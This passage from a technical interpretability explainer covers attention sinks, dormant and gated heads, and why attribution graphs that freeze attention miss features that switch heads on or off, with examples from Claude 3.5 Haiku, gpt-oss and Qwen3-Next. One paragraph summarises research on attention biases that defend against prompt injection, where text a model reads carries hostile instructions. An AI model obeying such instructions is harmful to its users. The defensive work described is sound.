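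Of the 21 neurons, 17 belong to a type that makes up 0.2% of all neurons in the model. Gerstner and Schütze call them depletion neurons, because each one detects a direction in the stream and writes roughly its opposite. If the guessed signs are right, these neurons respond when the stream points away from the sink's key and push it back toward the key, which would keep off heads that might otherwise switch on. One neuron in layer 30 passed the test for 15 heads in layer 31. A diagram that explained each of those heads separately would leave out this shared control. But the evidence comes from weights alone, and nobody removed the neurons to test their effect on the heads.

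Other parts of a model can also respond to whether a head is on. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studied entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, which change how confident a prediction is without favouring particular tokens. These neurons respond strongly when a text repeats itself. Ablating the induction heads greatly reduced the activation of most of these neurons. Giving every repeated token the heads' average output during repetition brought the activations back close to normal. The neurons therefore seem to depend mostly on whether the induction heads are active, and little on which token they copy. The same average output had little effect before the repetition began, so the neurons probably also need another signal.

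### What a graph with fixed attention leaves out

Attribution graphs are now a common way to draw circuits. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the version that Anthropic uses for its Claude models. They train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward blocks as sums of sparse features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. For a given prompt, the graph shows how the active features affect one another and the output.

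To make these effects add up, Ameisen and colleagues record the attention weights from a normal run and hold them fixed. They do the same with the divisors in the normalisation steps. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A = (activation of s) × (change in the input to t per unit of s),

where the change can pass through residual connections and the output-value paths of heads, but not through the attention weights. The edges into a feature add up to its input, apart from constant terms. The graph therefore accounts for what moved between tokens, but not for why the heads moved it.

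How much it matters that a graph holds attention fixed depends on how we read the sink. If the sink is a no-op, the first token correctly has almost no edges to later positions. If the sink adds a constant, the constant appears in the graph as edges from the first token. If the sink is a switch, the graph has no edges showing what turns the head on or off. The massive activations in Llama 2 7B would be an extreme case. Deleting them ruins the model, but a graph with fixed attention would give them only weak edges to later tokens, because the sink's value vectors are short.

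Ameisen and colleagues call the omission a serious limitation that makes some graphs "essentially useless". For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but no explanation of why the heads attended there. In another prompt, an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect it acts mainly by changing attention.

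Dormant heads are also a problem, because a head that writes nothing on a prompt leaves no edge to explain. Ameisen and colleagues face the same difficulty with features that are inactive because other features suppress them. They compare pairs of prompts, such as questions about Michael Jordan and about an invented "Michael Batkin", and focus on features that are active on at least one. The same comparison could reveal a head that is active on one prompt and dormant on the other.

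### A feature that acts only through the sink

To see how the omission arises, suppose a head can attend to the start marker, whose value is zero, or to an open bracket, whose value adds 4 to the score of a closing bracket. At the querying position, a feature F is 1 in computer code and 0 in prose. When F is 1, it lowers the sink logit from 6 to −2 and affects nothing else.

| | F = 0 (prose) | F = 1 (code) |
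|---|---|---|
| Sink logit | 6 | −2 |
| Logit of the open bracket | 2 | 2 |
| Sink weight a | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Score added to the closing bracket | 0.07 | 3.93 |
| Edge from the open bracket, attention fixed | 0.07 | 3.93 |
| Edge from F, attention fixed | 0 | 0 |

In code, the graph attributes the whole 3.93 to the open bracket. Deleting F from the real model would lower the score to 0.07, so 3.86 of it depends on F. With the attention weights fixed at their values for code, deleting F changes nothing, so its edge is zero.

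Even when attention is allowed to vary, a gradient misses most of the effect if the head is fully on or off, because the sigmoid is almost flat there. At F = 1, the gradient of the score with respect to F is 4 × 8 × 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.57, less than a sixth of the true effect. It is equally small at F = 0. Averaging the gradient over F from 0 to 1 gives the correct 3.86, because the average includes the steep middle of the curve.

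Experiments on the real model would detect F if someone thought to change it. Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by changing features in the real model, but they choose those features from the graph, so they are unlikely to test a feature without an edge.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover the query-key path. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is a product of the query vector and the key vector. If each residual stream vector is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

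(activation of i at the query) × (activation of j at the key) × (f_i · W_QK f_j),

where f_i and f_j are the feature vectors and W_QK combines the query and key matrices. Further terms cover constant biases and the part of each vector that the features fail to reproduce. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge, so a researcher can go from an edge to the heads behind it, and from there to the feature pairs behind their scores.

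In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attend to "Sally" partly because of a feature on that token that represents the name of an aunt or uncle. Suppressing this feature only in the query-key path of those heads, about 3% to 10% of all heads, made the model answer with generic aunts' names. When the attention of all other heads was frozen, suppressing it in fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. Kamath and colleagues suspect that, without this freezing, later heads compensate by starting to attend to "Sally".

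Another of their cases closely resembles a switch. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another group does when it doesn't, and both read fairly generic features from the word. Changing the colour features that feed these heads' queries shifted the attention of both groups and turned the answer from "Yes" to "No". Much of the information therefore lies in which heads are active, and a record of the copied content would not explain that. The experiment does not establish that these heads attend to a sink when they do not attend to "banana".

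The formula from Kamath and colleagues also applies to the first token, though they do not discuss it. The sink's key is nearly constant, so the terms for the sink logit reduce to a sum over features at the querying position. Each term is the feature's activation times f_i · (W_Qᵀ k_s), apart from scaling. Gurnee and colleagues used the same score, with neurons in place of features. The constant query bias that helps create GPT-2's sinks would appear as a separate term.

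Researchers may overlook the right term even when it is available. In the bracket example, a researcher would start from the strong edge that leaves the open bracket and ask why the head attended there. The bracket's logit is 2 with or without F, so F does not appear in the explanation. F contributes only to the sink's logit, by −8, and no edge leads there because the sink's value is zero.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that attention depends on competition between positions, and that their method gives the terms for every position but does not automatically pick out the ones that held attention back. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) make the same point about rules such as "attend to A if present, otherwise B" in *HeadVis*, a tool for studying single heads. A head can follow such a rule by scoring A above B, but because they had studied one pair of tokens at a time, the rule "would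 be invisible to us". A head that attends to a match if there is one, and otherwise to the sink, follows this kind of rule.

An example from Luger and colleagues shows how hard it can be to find the boundary between on and off. The model splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and an early head attends from the second part to the first. When they tried the years one by one, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, although both the attention patterns and the feature pairs had suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999.

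A circuit could show the competition directly by giving each head an extra node at each query. The node's value would be log E − z_s, whose sigmoid is 1 − a. In the bracket example, this value is −4 + 8F, so F gets an edge of +8 and the head turns on as the node rises from −4 to 4. With many tokens, a small change in log E is the average of the changes in their logits, weighted by r_j. A feature's edge into the node is then approximately its effect on that average minus its effect on the sink logit.

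*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) does part of this with ACC++, a method whose attributions account for competition in the softmax. Its conference version, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, adds that the method needs only one run of the model and no replacement network. Applied to indirect object identification in three language models, ACC++ found no single circuit for the task. The circuits changed systematically with prompt structure and fell into a few groups. Heads that switch on for some sentence structures could produce this pattern, but so could heads that stay on and attend to different tokens.

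### Reading the switch in gpt-oss

Part of this is easier in models with a built-in sink or gate. In gpt-oss, each head has a learned sink logit s, and the switch is the factor σ(log E − s), a single number that a researcher can read directly for each head and query.

Because s never changes, a feature can turn the head on or off only by changing how well the text matches the query. If the bracket head had a learned sink and no attention to the first token, F would have to raise the bracket's own logit to turn the head on. The method of Kamath and colleagues would then find F in the usual place, among the terms for the bracket.

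*Heads of Security* (2026) adds trained biases to the attention logits to make models more robust against prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains hostile instructions. In gpt-oss, adding the same bias to every text token but not to the sink shifts attention between the text and the sink. With s = 5 and log E = 1.55, a bias of 3 raises the factor from 0.03 to 0.39 without changing the relative weights of the text tokens. If the sink receives the same bias, the biases cancel in the softmax. The method therefore includes a trainable bias for the sink, which starts equal to the others so that the biases initially have no effect.

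The factor is a complete description only if the learned slot is the only sink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found first-token sinks in gpt-oss-20b, mainly in the middle layers. The sinks' strength rises and falls from layer to layer, probably because layers with a limited attention window alternate with layers that can attend to the whole text. Fu and colleagues report no first-token sink in example attention maps from models with learned sinks or gates. These few maps don't cover every head, so the two findings may come from different heads or layers.

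Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the first token survives as a sink because the learned slot has no value vector and so cannot supply a bias. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this, because the MiniMax model had a learned slot like that of gpt-oss and still kept first-token sinks, especially in heads where the slot received little attention. It seems more likely that each head puts its surplus attention in one of two interchangeable places. If heads needed a constant from the first token, we would expect more of them to use both it and the slot. However, the only evidence is a plot of attention weights. MiniMax left the slot out of its final design, partly because the slot did not fully remove the first-token sink.

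Where a first-token sink remains in gpt-oss, a neuron like those Gurnee and colleagues found could still turn a head off by raising the first token's logit.

### Reading the gates in Qwen3-Next

An explicit gate is simpler to explain than a sink because it depends only on the residual stream at the querying position. Once the normalisation divisor is fixed, the input to the gate's sigmoid is a sum of contributions from the features at that position, with no competing scores from other tokens. A circuit diagram could therefore show ordinary edges from features to the gate.

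Fu and colleagues describe Qwen3-Next as having one gate value per head. But in vLLM's code for running the model, *qwen3 next*, the gate has as many entries as the query, which implies a separate value for each entry of the head's output. A head can then be partly on. If half of its gate values are 1 and half are 0, their average is the same as if every value were 0.5, but the outputs differ. Comparing the head's output before and after the gate avoids this ambiguity.

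These gates also cover only part of the model. Raschka, in *gated attention*, reports that Qwen3-Next has 48 layers and that one layer of gated softmax attention follows every three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a form of attention without a softmax. Only 12 layers therefore have the kind of head discussed here.

Fu and colleagues used the built-in factors to map head activity in gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next, and compared the results with 1 − a in Llama 3.1 8B. All three models use their heads as unevenly as the smaller models described earlier. The map helps researchers choose heads to study more closely, but a circuit for a particular prompt must show the value at each query and the features that set it.

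A head can be mostly off even when its gate is open. Fu and colleagues point out that tokens in a gated model may still absorb surplus attention. If the gate is 0.9 but the first token receives 0.9 of the attention and has a negligible value vector, the remaining tokens contribute at only 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, of full strength. A diagram of such a head has to show both the gate and the sink weight.
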